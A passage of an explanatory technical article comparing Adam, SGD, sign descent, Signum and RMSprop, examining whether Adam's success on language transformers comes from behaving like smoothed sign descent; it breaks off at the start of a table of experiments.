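# Adam as Smoothed Sign Descent, and Whether Equalizing Updates Across Coordinates Explains Its Success

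## Gradient descent, Adam and the gap between them on transformers

Adam is an algorithm for adjusting a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce its errors. Kingma and Ba (2014) presented it as a general method for noisy problems with many parameters. It is now the standard way to train transformers, the network design behind today's language models, usually in a variant called AdamW that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler algorithm, trains many image networks about as well as Adam does but usually does much worse on language transformers. Researchers still disagree about why. A common explanation is that Adam is essentially a smoothed form of sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses the data only to decide whether each weight goes up or down.

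### Loss, gradient, noise and momentum

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or a piece of a word) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6.

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If a weight's entry is +3, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003, so the weight should go down. Each weight is called a coordinate, and a large model has billions of them.

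Gradient descent subtracts from each coordinate its gradient entry times a constant, the learning rate. Take a toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss $50a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2$, which is lowest when both are zero. The gradient is $(100a,\ b)$, so at $a = b = 1$ it is $(100,\ 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, $a$ reaches zero in one step while $b$ creeps to 0.99, and after a hundred steps $b$ still stands at 0.37. A learning rate of 0.03 would speed up $b$, but $a$ would then jump from 1 to −2, then to 4, and run away. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 brings both weights to zero after a hundred steps. (The example flatters sign descent, because both weights start equally far from their targets.)

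*Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, describes the same problem in general terms: the gradient is often large in directions that need a small step and small in directions that need a large one. Its size also tends to differ between layers, so a single learning rate for all weights is a poor compromise.

Computing the gradient on all the training data takes a lot of computation, so SGD estimates it from a batch, a small random sample. The difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient is called gradient noise. If a coordinate's full gradient is 1.0, its batch gradient might be 0.7 on one batch and 1.4 on the next. Making the batch four times as large halves the typical error, and a full batch, meaning the whole training set, has no sampling noise.

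Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones. Hinton and colleagues compare it to a ball rolling over the loss surface, which picks up speed along a gentle but consistent slope and stops swinging across a ravine. If a coordinate's gradient stays at +1, the average settles at 1. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1, an average that keeps 90% of its old value at each step ends up alternating between only about +0.05 and −0.05.

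### The update rules in one notation

Let $w_t$ stand for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on that step's batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate. Two running averages, both starting at zero, do most of the work. The first moment $m$ averages the gradient,

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1},$$

and the second moment $v$ averages its square, separately for each coordinate:

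$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1} .$$ The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how long the averages remember, roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ steps: ten steps for 0.9, a thousand for 0.999. Adam also corrects both averages for their start at zero. It divides $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ to get the corrected average $\hat m_t$, and it divides $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ to get $\hat v_t$.

Each rule subtracts a different quantity from $w_t$. The last two columns of the table give the distance each coordinate moves per step in a two-coordinate model with steady gradients of 10 and 0.001, once the averages have settled.

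| Rule | Subtracted from $w_t$ | Averages stored per weight | Step at gradient 10 | Step at gradient 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | $\eta\, m_t$ | 1 | $10\eta$ | $0.001\eta$ |
| Normalized gradient descent | $\eta\, g_t / \lVert g_t \rVert$ | 0 | about $\eta$ | $0.0001\eta$ |
| Sign descent | $\eta\, \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$ | 0 | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Signum | $\eta\, \mathrm{sign}(m_t)$ | 1 | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
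| RMSprop | $\eta\, g_t / (\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon)$ | 1 | about $\eta$ | about $\eta$ |
| Adam | $\eta\, \hat m_t / (\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon)$ | 2 | about $\eta$ | about $\eta$ |

SGD moves the first coordinate ten thousand times as far as the second. Normalized gradient descent divides the whole gradient by its length $\lVert g_t \rVert$, which fixes the size of the step but not its direction, so the ratio stays at ten thousand to one. The other four rules remove it. Sign descent, called signSGD when the gradient comes from a batch, keeps only the sign of each coordinate. RMSprop, an unpublished method by Tijmen Tieleman that Hinton and colleagues presented in their lectures, divides each coordinate by the typical size of its recent gradients. Adam divides the averaged gradient in the same way.

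Adam differs from the other three rules when a coordinate's gradient keeps changing sign. Suppose again that the gradient alternates between +1 and −1. Sign descent and RMSprop move the weight back and forth by $\eta$. Signum does too, because it uses only the sign of the average $m$, not its small size. Adam divides an $m$ of about 0.05 by a $\sqrt{v}$ of 1, so it moves the weight by only about $0.05\eta$.

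In their version of momentum, Hinton and colleagues sum past gradients without the factor $1-\beta_1$. This omission only rescales the learning rate. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) make a more consequential change in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* by accumulating the signs of past gradients, whereas Signum takes the sign of the accumulated gradient. In their version, a coordinate whose gradient alternates in sign barely moves.

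The correction for initializing $m$ and $v$ at zero matters mostly in the first steps. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first gradient $g_1$ gives $m_1 = 0.1\,g_1$ and $v_1 = 0.001\,g_1^2$, so the uncorrected step would have size about $3.2\eta$. The correction rescales $m_1$ to $g_1$ and $v_1$ to $g_1^2$, which reduces the step size to $\eta$.

Kingma and Ba recommended $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, with a learning rate of 0.001. Developers of language models more often choose $\beta_2 = 0.95$, because the shorter memory helps prevent sudden jumps in the loss. *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), a paper on choosing step sizes for large models, uses 0.9, 0.95 and $10^{-8}$ for AdamW. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and otherwise has little effect, because a steady gradient must be as small as $10^{-8}$ before $\varepsilon$ halves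 the step.

Kingma and Ba pointed out two properties that follow from the formula. Multiplying every gradient by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $c$, so the step stays the same. The step in each coordinate is also never much larger than $\eta$, except where the gradient is almost always zero, which makes a workable learning rate easier to guess in advance.

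### The gap

Until about 2018, most practitioners regarded Adam as a tool for quick experiments, because SGD with momentum gave networks that were more accurate on unseen data (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025, *Is your batch size the problem?*). Transformers changed that, and some early reports described transformer language models as untrainable with SGD. Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the contrast on small models. SGD and Adam ended fairly close together on two image tasks with convolutional networks, but the gap was larger and more consistent on three text tasks with transformers.

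More recently, *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) measured the gap in a language model with 160 million weights. It tuned each optimizer separately and compared the resulting models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Adam reached 21.86 and SGD 53.62. Part of that difference comes from rare, very large gradients that disrupt SGD's training. Clipping, a common precaution that caps the overall length of each gradient, improved SGD to 37.76, still far behind Adam.

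The gap also depends on the batch size. Srećković and colleagues trained a model of the same size on a fixed amount of text, with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. Well-tuned SGD with momentum matched Adam at the smallest batch size and fell further behind at each larger one. In a model with a billion weights and batches of 16 sequences, SGD finished ahead of Adam. But batches that small make poor use of parallel hardware, so large training runs avoid them.

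The gap between Adam and SGD does not depend only on whether the model is a transformer. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tuned both optimizers on text, images, genomes and molecules. With a small GPT-style transformer on web text, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. On ImageNet-21K images, SGD's loss was 13% lower than Adam's with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and about 12% lower with a transformer. Adam kept its lead on text even after they replaced the transformer's attention layers with convolutions. The fact to explain is therefore narrower than the usual slogan. At ordinary batch sizes, Adam beats SGD by a wide margin on language models, but its lead on image networks is small or absent.

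Other optimizers now compete with Adam. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company DeepSeek reports training most parts of its models with Muon, an optimizer that normalizes each weight matrix as a whole. It kept AdamW for the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token), the final prediction layer and the normalization weights. The gains from such methods seem to shrink as models grow. Wen et al. (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best of them were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, concludes from the literature up to August 2026 that no method replaces AdamW in every setting.

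### Why look for a simpler stand-in?

Adam is hard to analyse because it combines two moving averages with different decay rates, and the current gradient enters both the numerator and the denominator of the update. According to Kunstner and colleagues, analyses under the standard assumptions show only that Adam does not do much worse than gradient descent, which does little to explain why it does so much better. Sign descent is easier to analyse. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, proved that it converges on the kind of non-convex loss surface that neural networks have, and related its speed to how evenly the gradient, the noise and the curvature are spread over the coordinates. They also found that Signum matched Adam on ImageNet, though the gap between Adam and gradient descent is smaller on image tasks.

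Sign descent has a practical advantage over Adam because it needs less memory. Adam stores two extra numbers for every weight, which at 32 bits each takes 8 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights. Signum needs half of that, and plain sign descent needs none. The saving matters to developers now. For its model's embeddings and prediction layer, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) replaced Adam with a method that stores only a momentum average, and reported better results as well.

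If a stand-in that lacks one of Adam's ingredients performs as well as Adam, that ingredient was not the reason for Adam's success. Orvieto and Gower ruled out two candidates this way. Final perplexity hardly changed when they left out the correction for starting the averages at zero, or when they varied $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-6}$. Raising $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-3}$, which is large enough to interfere with the division by $\sqrt{v}$, increased perplexity to 23.34. The remaining candidates are the averaging of the gradient and the division by its recent size, and there are four views of what these accomplish.

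One view is that Adam works because its steps closely resemble those of sign descent, so the signs of the gradients contain nearly all the information it needs. A second is that Adam works because it evens out update sizes, which lets weights with tiny gradients move as far as the rest. A third is that equal steps help, but a real part of Adam's lead comes from also shortening its steps in coordinates where the gradient is noisy. A fourth is that $v$ roughly measures curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends along each coordinate, so dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ shortens the steps where a long one would overshoot.

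## How RMSprop and Adam turn into sign descent

Adam grew out of Rprop, an algorithm that uses only the signs of gradients. Riedmiller and Braun published Rprop in the early 1990s, and about twenty years later Tieleman devised RMSprop to make the idea work on small batches. Setting RMSprop's or Adam's memory of past gradients to zero undoes his change and leaves sign descent. But nobody trains a serious model at that setting, so we can infer little from this limit alone about how sign-like Adam's steps are in practice.

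### From Rprop to RMSprop

Rprop gives each weight its own step size and ignores the size of the gradient, so a weight on a plateau, where the gradient is tiny, still moves by its full step size. As Hinton and colleagues described it in their 2012 lecture, a weight's step size grows by a factor of about 1.2 when its last two gradients agree in sign, and shrinks by about half when they disagree. The step size must stay between a millionth and 50.

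This works when each gradient comes from the full training set, but it fails on small batches. In the lecture's example, a weight receives a gradient of +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth. The ten gradients sum to zero, so the weight should stay roughly where it is, as it does under SGD with a small learning rate. Rprop moves it nine times one way and once back, so if the step size stays at $\eta$, the weight drifts by $8\eta$ every ten batches.

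The fault lies in the divisor. Taking the sign of a gradient is the same as dividing it by its own size, so Rprop divides by 0.1 on nine batches and by 0.9 on the tenth, which destroys the balance between them. RMSprop divides neighbouring batches by nearly the same number, the root mean square of recent gradients. Over the ten batches that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.9^2}{10}} = \sqrt{0.09} = 0.3 .$$

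Dividing by 0.3 gives nine steps of $\eta/3$ one way and one step of $3\eta$ back, and these cancel.

They cancel exactly only if the divisor stays constant. The lecture's version of RMSprop uses $\beta_2 = 0.9$, a memory of about ten batches, so the divisor jumps at each large gradient and then declines until the next one. If the pattern repeats indefinitely, the weight drifts by about $0.7\eta$ every ten batches, compared with $8\eta$ for the sign rule. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the drift is below $0.01\eta$, so a longer memory in $v$ leaves less of the sign rule's error.

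### The limit of zero memory

Sign descent returns when that memory disappears. In RMSprop, setting $\beta_2$ to zero removes the past from $v_t$, and setting $\varepsilon$ to zero removes the constant in the denominator:

$$v_t = g_t^2, \qquad \sqrt{v_t} = |g_t|, \qquad \eta\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} = \eta\,\frac{g_t}{|g_t|} = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

Kunstner and colleagues give this derivation. If the gradient is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, and by the usual convention the weight doesn't change. Adam has the average $m$ in its numerator, so it also needs $\beta_1 = 0$, which makes $m_t = g_t$. The corrections for starting the averages at zero then equal 1 and have no effect. Bernstein and colleagues reached the same result by letting both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ go to zero.

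If only $\beta_2$ goes to zero, the step becomes $\eta\, m_t/|g_t|$, an average of many gradients divided by the size of the latest one. Suppose $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and a coordinate's gradient has long been 1, but the next batch gives 0.001. The average $m$ is still about 0.9, so the step is about $900\eta$, and it would grow without limit as the latest gradient approached zero. Signum would move the weight by $\eta$, because it uses only the sign of $m$, which is $m/|m|$. As long as Adam averages gradients ($\beta_1 > 0$), no choice of its constants makes $\sqrt{v}$ equal to $|m|$ for every sequence of gradients, so Signum is not a special case of Adam.

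The example also breaks a rule in the original paper. Kingma and Ba gave $\eta$ as the ceiling on Adam's step whenever $1-\beta_1$ is no larger than $\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. Here those numbers are 0.1 and 1, so the condition holds, yet the step is 900 times the ceiling. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, gives the correct one. Once the averages have settled, and with $\varepsilon = 0$,

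$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}} \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}} \qquad \text{if } \beta_1^2 < \beta_2 ,$$

and there is no ceiling otherwise. With equal constants the ceiling is exactly 1. It is about 1.2 for the pair 0.9 and 0.95 that language-model developers favour, and about 7.3 for the original defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, though only an unusual run of rising gradients comes close to that.

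### The opposite limit

The constant $\varepsilon$ leads away from sign descent. If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator is nearly the same for every coordinate:

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\hat m_t .$$

Apart from the correction to $\hat m$, which matters only early on, this is SGD with momentum and a learning rate of $\eta/\varepsilon$. In the earlier example of two coordinates with steady gradients of 10 and 0.001, Adam moves both by the same distance when $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it moves the first about twice as far as the second, and with $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ about 9,900 times as far, close to SGD's ratio of 10,000. So $\varepsilon$ acts as a soft threshold. Coordinates whose typical gradient is well above it take normalized steps, and those well below it take SGD steps.

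*On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) uses this limit to argue that a fully tuned Adam can never do worse than SGD with momentum, because Adam can imitate it. Experiments on image and language tasks supported this when $\varepsilon$ was tuned along with the other settings. The paper also notes that most comparisons leave $\varepsilon$ at its default, although developers of some image networks had trained with RMSprop at values as large as 0.001 or even 1. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that as $\varepsilon$ grew, Adam's accuracy on data unlike the training data moved towards that of SGD with momentum.

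SignSGD and SGD with momentum are thus both extreme cases of Adam's formula. This alone does not mean that Adam as ordinarily used resembles signSGD, since by the same reasoning it would also be essentially SGD.

### How far practice is from the limit

Ordinary settings are far from zero memory, since the denominator averages over about 20 steps at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and far more at 0.999. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models to compare eleven optimizers. When they retuned AdamW for longer runs of a model with 124 million weights, 0.999 gave better results than the widely used 0.95. They suggest raising $\beta_2$ further as training gets longer, which moves Adam away from the sign limit.

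SignSGD, the limiting case, performs poorly at ordinary batch sizes. In Orvieto and Gower's experiments, Adam reached a perplexity of 21.86 and signSGD reached only 36.78. RMSprop without momentum, which differs from signSGD only in the memory of $v$, reached 27.04, so restoring that memory closed about two thirds of the perplexity gap between signSGD and Adam. If Adam works because it resembles sign descent, the resemblance has to come from how its steps behave at normal settings.

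### Sign steps at ordinary settings

Adam's first step is a sign step, $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_1)$, in every coordinate for any $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, because the bias-corrected averages equal $g_1$ and $g_1^2$. This happens because both averages start at zero. Without the correction, the step would have a different length but would still be the same size in every coordinate.

The effect can fade by the second step. At the default settings, the second step is again $\eta$ if a coordinate's second gradient repeats the first, but only $0.05\eta$ if the gradient keeps its size and changes sign. Abduweili and Liu (2024) plotted the distribution of step sizes over a network's weights in *Revisiting the Initial Steps in Adaptive Gradient Descent Optimization*. Many weights moved by exactly the learning rate at the first step, and later steps were smaller.

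Abuduweili and Liu consider this first step harmful. When they trained a transformer to translate German into English without a warm-up (a period of very small learning rates at the start), the loss rose early in training. They blamed the sign-like step, which turns tiny gradients into full-sized moves, and found that training was more stable when $v$ started at a positive value $v_0$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's first step then divides $g_1$ by $\sqrt{g_1^2 + 999\,v_0}$, so if $v_0 = g_1^2$, the weight moves by only about $0.03\eta$ instead of $\eta$. Because this change also shrinks the first step, much as a warm-up does, its success doesn't show whether the original steps did damage because they were equal in size or because they were large.

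Later in training, Adam takes sign steps wherever the gradient is steady. If a coordinate's gradient stays at $g$ for longer than both memories, $m$ settles at $g$ and $v$ at $g^2$, and the step is $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. A small learning rate can create this situation, because the weights barely move within the span of the memory and the gradient has little chance to change. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, turned this into a theorem for full-batch training. They hold $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed and assume that the gradient is bounded and cannot change abruptly. As the learning rate goes to zero, the paths of both RMSprop and Adam then converge to the path on which each coordinate moves at speed

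$$-\frac{g}{|g|+\varepsilon},$$

which is sign descent except where the gradient is about as small as $\varepsilon$. In their experiment with a small image classifier, the loss curves of Adam, RMSprop and sign descent nearly coincided early in training at small learning rates.

Ma and colleagues use the theorem to explain why Adam's loss falls so fast at the start. On the one-dimensional loss $c\,x^2$, sign descent from a starting point $x_0 > 0$ reaches the minimum in about $x_0/\eta$ steps, however steep the curve is. Gradient descent takes longer on flatter curves.

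The theorem requires the memory to be short compared with the time over which the gradient changes. Ma and colleagues also worked out the case where the memory lengthens as the learning rate shrinks, so that the amount the gradient changes within the memory stays the same. Adam then follows a different path, on which the averages lag behind the gradient, and it matches sign descent only at the beginning. Sampling noise is also a problem, because a smaller learning rate makes the full gradient steadier from one step to the next but doesn't reduce the differences between batches. To describe Adam on ordinary batches, we need a formula that also holds for unsteady gradients.

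### The damping factor

Such a formula follows from rewriting the denominator. Adding and subtracting $m^2$ under the root gives, for any coordinate where $m$ is not zero,

$$\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{m^2 + (v-m^2)} = |m|\,\sqrt{1+\frac{v-m^2}{m^2}} .$$

Since $m = |m|\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$, the $|m|$ cancels:

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \gamma\;\mathrm{sign}(m), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{v-m^2}{m^2}}} = \frac{|m|}{\sqrt v} .$$

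*Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2018) introduced this interpretation, in which every Adam step is a Signum step multiplied by a damping factor $\gamma$. It is exact apart from $\varepsilon$. Because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, $v - m^2$ estimates how much the coordinate's gradient varies from batch to batch. Dividing it by $m^2$ gives the relative variance, which compares the noise with the signal. The factor $\gamma$ is close to 1 when the gradient is steady and small when it is noisy. Balles and Hennig argue that this form of damping is close to optimal.

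Take two coordinates whose gradients both average 0.1, one with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose for now that $m$ and $v$ equal the true averages. In the steady coordinate,

$$v = 0.1^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.0101, \qquad \gamma = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.0101}} \approx 0.995,$$

and in the noisy one,

$$v = 0.1^2 + 1^2 = 1.01, \qquad \gamma = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1.01}} \approx 0.0995 .$$

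Adam moves the steady weight ten times as far as the noisy one. Signum, with the same $m$, would move both by $\eta$, and SGD would move both by $0.1\eta$.

In real training, $m$ is noisy. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ it averages only about ten gradients, so its standard deviation in the noisy coordinate is 0.23, more than twice its mean. If the noise follows a bell curve, $m$ has the wrong sign there about a third of the time. Adam's steps in that coordinate have a typical (root-mean-square) size of about $0.25\eta$, but their average is $0.1\eta$ because steps in the wrong direction cancel some of those in the right direction.

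Noise damps the plain sign rule in a similar way. In the same coordinate 54% of the batch gradients are positive, so sign descent takes 54 steps the right way for every 46 the wrong way, and its average movement is $0.08\eta$ per step. For bell-shaped noise that is much larger than the mean gradient $\mu$, the average sign is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma} \approx 0.8\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma},$$

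where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Adam's average movement in such a coordinate is about $\mu/\sigma$ times the learning rate, because $\sqrt v$ is then close to $\sigma$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, built a theory of signSGD on this effect. In the regression model they study, signSGD behaves on average like SGD with each coordinate rescaled according to its noise.

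Sign descent and Adam are more alike in their average movement than in their individual steps. On average, both move at nearly full speed along coordinates with steady gradients and slowly along coordinates with noisy ones. But sign descent moves every coordinate by $\eta$ at each step, even when the direction is nearly random, and this extra noise helps explain why sign methods do badly with small batches.

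$v - m^2$ can also be large without noise, because $m$ and $v$ usually average over different stretches of time. Suppose a coordinate's gradient has no noise and has long been exactly 1, then drops to 0.1 and stays there for a hundred steps. At the default settings, $m$ is now 0.1, but most of $v$ still comes from the old gradients, so $\gamma$ is about 0.1 and the weight moves as little as it would with a very noisy gradient. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the old gradients have mostly faded from $v$, and $\gamma$ is about 0.8.

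A rising gradient has the opposite effect. If the gradient stays at 0.1 for a long time and then jumps to 1 for ten steps, the default settings give $m \approx 0.69$ and $v \approx 0.02$. The supposed variance is then negative, and $\gamma$ is 4.9, so Adam takes a step almost five times as large as Signum's.

Equal memories remove this problem. For $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, Orvieto and Gower proved that $v_t - m_t^2$ is $\beta$ times a running average of $(g_t - m_{t-1})^2$, the squared surprise in each new gradient. This quantity is never negative, so $\gamma$ never exceeds 1. They also proved that no such formula exists when the two constants differ. (A steady decline still counts as variation for a while, but it fades from both averages at the same rate.)

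In tests at three batch sizes, Orvieto and Gower found that setting $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal did little harm, never worsening perplexity by more than 0.3 compared with the best $\beta_2$ they tried. Ma and colleagues had already observed that full-batch training ran most smoothly when the two constants were close.

### Two ways to add momentum to sign descent

Plain sign descent lacks Adam's averaging of the gradient, so most comparisons give it momentum. There are two ways to do this: Signum averages before taking the sign, and the momentum of signs averages afterwards. If $A$ stands for a running average with $\beta = 0.9$, the steps are

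$$\text{Signum: } \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(A[g]\big), \qquad\qquad \text{momentum of signs: } \eta\,A\big[\mathrm{sign}(g)\big].$$

RMSprop with momentum and Adam differ in the same way. Kingma and Ba pointed out that RMSprop with momentum rescales gradients before averaging them, whereas Adam averages first. Setting $\beta_2$ and $\varepsilon$ to zero therefore turns RMSprop with momentum into the momentum of signs. Signum keeps Adam's order of operations, but the same limit turns Adam into the step $m/|g|$, not into Signum.

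The order matters when gradients are noisy. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the lecture's repeating pattern of nine gradients of +0.1 and one of −0.9, and to the noisy coordinate with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. The noise in the second case is bell-shaped, RMSprop and Adam use $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and RMSprop has no momentum.

| Rule | Lecture pattern: net movement in ten batches | Noisy coordinate: average movement per step | Noisy coordinate: typical step size |
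|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | $8\eta$ | $0.08\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Momentum of signs | $8\eta$ | $0.08\eta$ | $0.24\eta$ |
| Signum | 0 | $0.34\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| RMSprop | about 0 | $0.10\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Adam | about 0 | $0.10\eta$ | $0.25\eta$ |

In the lecture's pattern, averaging the signs does not help, because taking the signs has already discarded the fact that the tenth gradient was nine times as large as the others. Signum averages the gradients before taking the sign, so it keeps that information. The large gradient makes the average negative for five batches, the small ones make it positive for the next five, and the steps cancel.

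In the noisy coordinate, the momentum of signs is closer to Adam than Signum is. It takes short steps, as Adam does, and moves almost as far on average. Signum takes full-sized steps, about two thirds of them in the right direction, so it moves more than three times as far as Adam. The momentum of signs is therefore the better stand-in for Adam when the noise is symmetric, but Signum is better when the noise is lopsided, with many small gradients one way and a rare large one the other way.

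Some studies of Adam test Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, while others test the momentum of signs, which averages the signs of successive gradients. Bernstein and colleagues introduced Signum, Balles and Hennig also took the sign of the averaged gradient, and Semenov and colleagues included Signum in their benchmark. Kunstner and colleagues tested the momentum of signs. Orvieto and Gower tuned both on the same language model, adding the momentum of signs only for completeness, and Signum did better. A weak result for one rule therefore does not necessarily apply to the other. The difference matters least in full-batch training, where Kunstner and colleagues got their most favourable results for sign descent. Without sampling noise, and once the averages have settled, the two rules differ only after a coordinate's true gradient changes sign.

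## The view that Adam works because it resembles sign descent

On this view, the signs of the averaged gradients account for nearly all of Adam's advantage over SGD, and the damping factor γ, which separates an Adam step from a pure sign step, adds only a small improvement. The best evidence is that when each step uses the whole data set, sign descent with momentum performs almost as well as Adam and much better than gradient descent. The view is weaker at small batch sizes, where sign descent can do worse than SGD.

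Bernstein and colleagues made an early case for this view by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Signum. They tuned only the initial learning rate and weight decay, and took all other settings from other researchers' recipes for SGD. They wrote that Signum's performance "rivals ADAM's in all experiments". Both methods also ended about 2% below well-tuned SGD in test accuracy. Because many good optimizers reach similar accuracy, this shared shortfall is better evidence that the two methods are similar than a shared success would be.

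### When equal steps beat gradient steps

If Adam succeeds because it resembles sign descent, then sign descent must have some advantage over gradient descent. This is surprising, because sign descent discards the size of every gradient entry. Standard theory does not explain such an advantage. It usually assumes only that the curvature of the loss stays within a fixed limit, and Kunstner and colleagues point out that the gradient step has the best guarantee under this assumption alone.

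Bernstein and colleagues found that signSGD has an advantage over SGD when noise is uneven across weights. In their toy problem, a hundred weights share a simple bowl-shaped loss, and the gradient of the first weight has noise with a standard deviation of 100. SGD makes large random changes to that weight unless its learning rate is tiny, which slows the other 99. SignSGD moves the noisy weight no further than the rest, so it converges faster.

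Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, found a second advantage that does not depend on noise. They compared two measures of curvature. For a quadratic loss, $L_2$ is the most that the gradient's length can change when the weights move a total distance of 1. $L_\infty$ is the most that the gradient's entries can change, added together, when no single weight moves by more than 1. Write $\lVert g\rVert_2$ for the gradient's length and $\lVert g\rVert_1$ for the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With the right learning rate, one step then lowers the loss by at least

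$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}{2L_2}\ \text{ for gradient descent}, \qquad \frac{\lVert g\rVert_1^2}{2L_\infty}\ \text{ for sign descent}.$$

(This version of sign descent still moves every weight by the same distance, but the distance shrinks as the gradient does.)

Suppose a model has a thousand weights, and the loss has a curvature of 1,000 along the first and 1 along each of the others. Then $L_2$ is 1,000 and $L_\infty$ is 1,999. If every gradient entry is 1, the loss is about 500 above its minimum. One step of sign descent is guaranteed to lower the loss by 250, while one step of gradient descent is guaranteed to lower it by only 0.5, because all the weights share the small learning rate that the steep one requires.

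Sign descent's advantage depends on how the steep direction lies relative to the weights. If that direction mixes all thousand weights equally instead of following the first one, $L_2$ stays at 1,000 but $L_\infty$ rises to a million, and sign descent's guarantee is never better than gradient descent's. Rotating the problem doesn't affect gradient descent, but it can make sign descent much worse.

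Sign descent therefore does well when curvature is much higher in a few directions than on average and these directions roughly align with individual weights. Balles and colleagues confirmed this on artificial quadratic problems, where gradient descent did much better if the curvature was fairly even and the high-curvature directions did not align with individual weights. They also cited earlier measurements that found both conditions in neural networks. Kunstner and colleagues considered it unclear whether such conditions accurately describe deep learning.

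### Shuffling the damping factor

Balles and colleagues also directly tested how much γ matters. An Adam step in each coordinate is $\eta\,\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$, so they kept the signs and changed γ. One variant of Adam randomly shuffled the values of γ among the coordinates at each step, and another gave every coordinate the average value.

The steady and noisy coordinates from the previous section had damping factors of about 0.995 and 0.0995, so Adam moves the steady weight ten times as far. If these two weights formed a whole array, the averaged variant would move both by about $0.55\eta$, and the shuffled variant would give the noisy weight the longer step half the time. If Adam's success depended on taking short steps in noisy coordinates, both variants should do worse than Adam.

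Balles and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks, one for 6 epochs (passes over the training data) on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and the other for 10 epochs on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Both variants performed very similarly to ordinary Adam, despite the slight disadvantage of using the learning rate that was best for ordinary Adam. They concluded that Adam is "primarily a sign-based method" and that adapting the step to each coordinate plays a secondary role.

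This is good evidence about those two networks, but it doesn't settle the question for language models. SGD does well on small image tasks, so Adam has little advantage there to explain. Balles and colleagues also shuffled and averaged separately within each array of weights, such as one weight matrix or one set of biases. If Adam damps a noisy layer more than a steady one, both variants preserve that difference. They also preserve changes in damping over time, since the average γ in an array falls when its gradients become noisier. The averaged variant is therefore Signum plus an automatic learning rate for each array.

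### Training without gradient noise

Kunstner and colleagues studied the question in transformers in 2023. A prominent hypothesis at the time was that batches of text occasionally produce very large gradient errors, and that Adam beats SGD because it tolerates them better. If so, Adam's advantage should shrink as the batches grow, and mostly disappear when each batch contains the whole training set.

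They tested this on two image tasks and three language tasks:

| Task | Network | Smallest batch | Steps | Full batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
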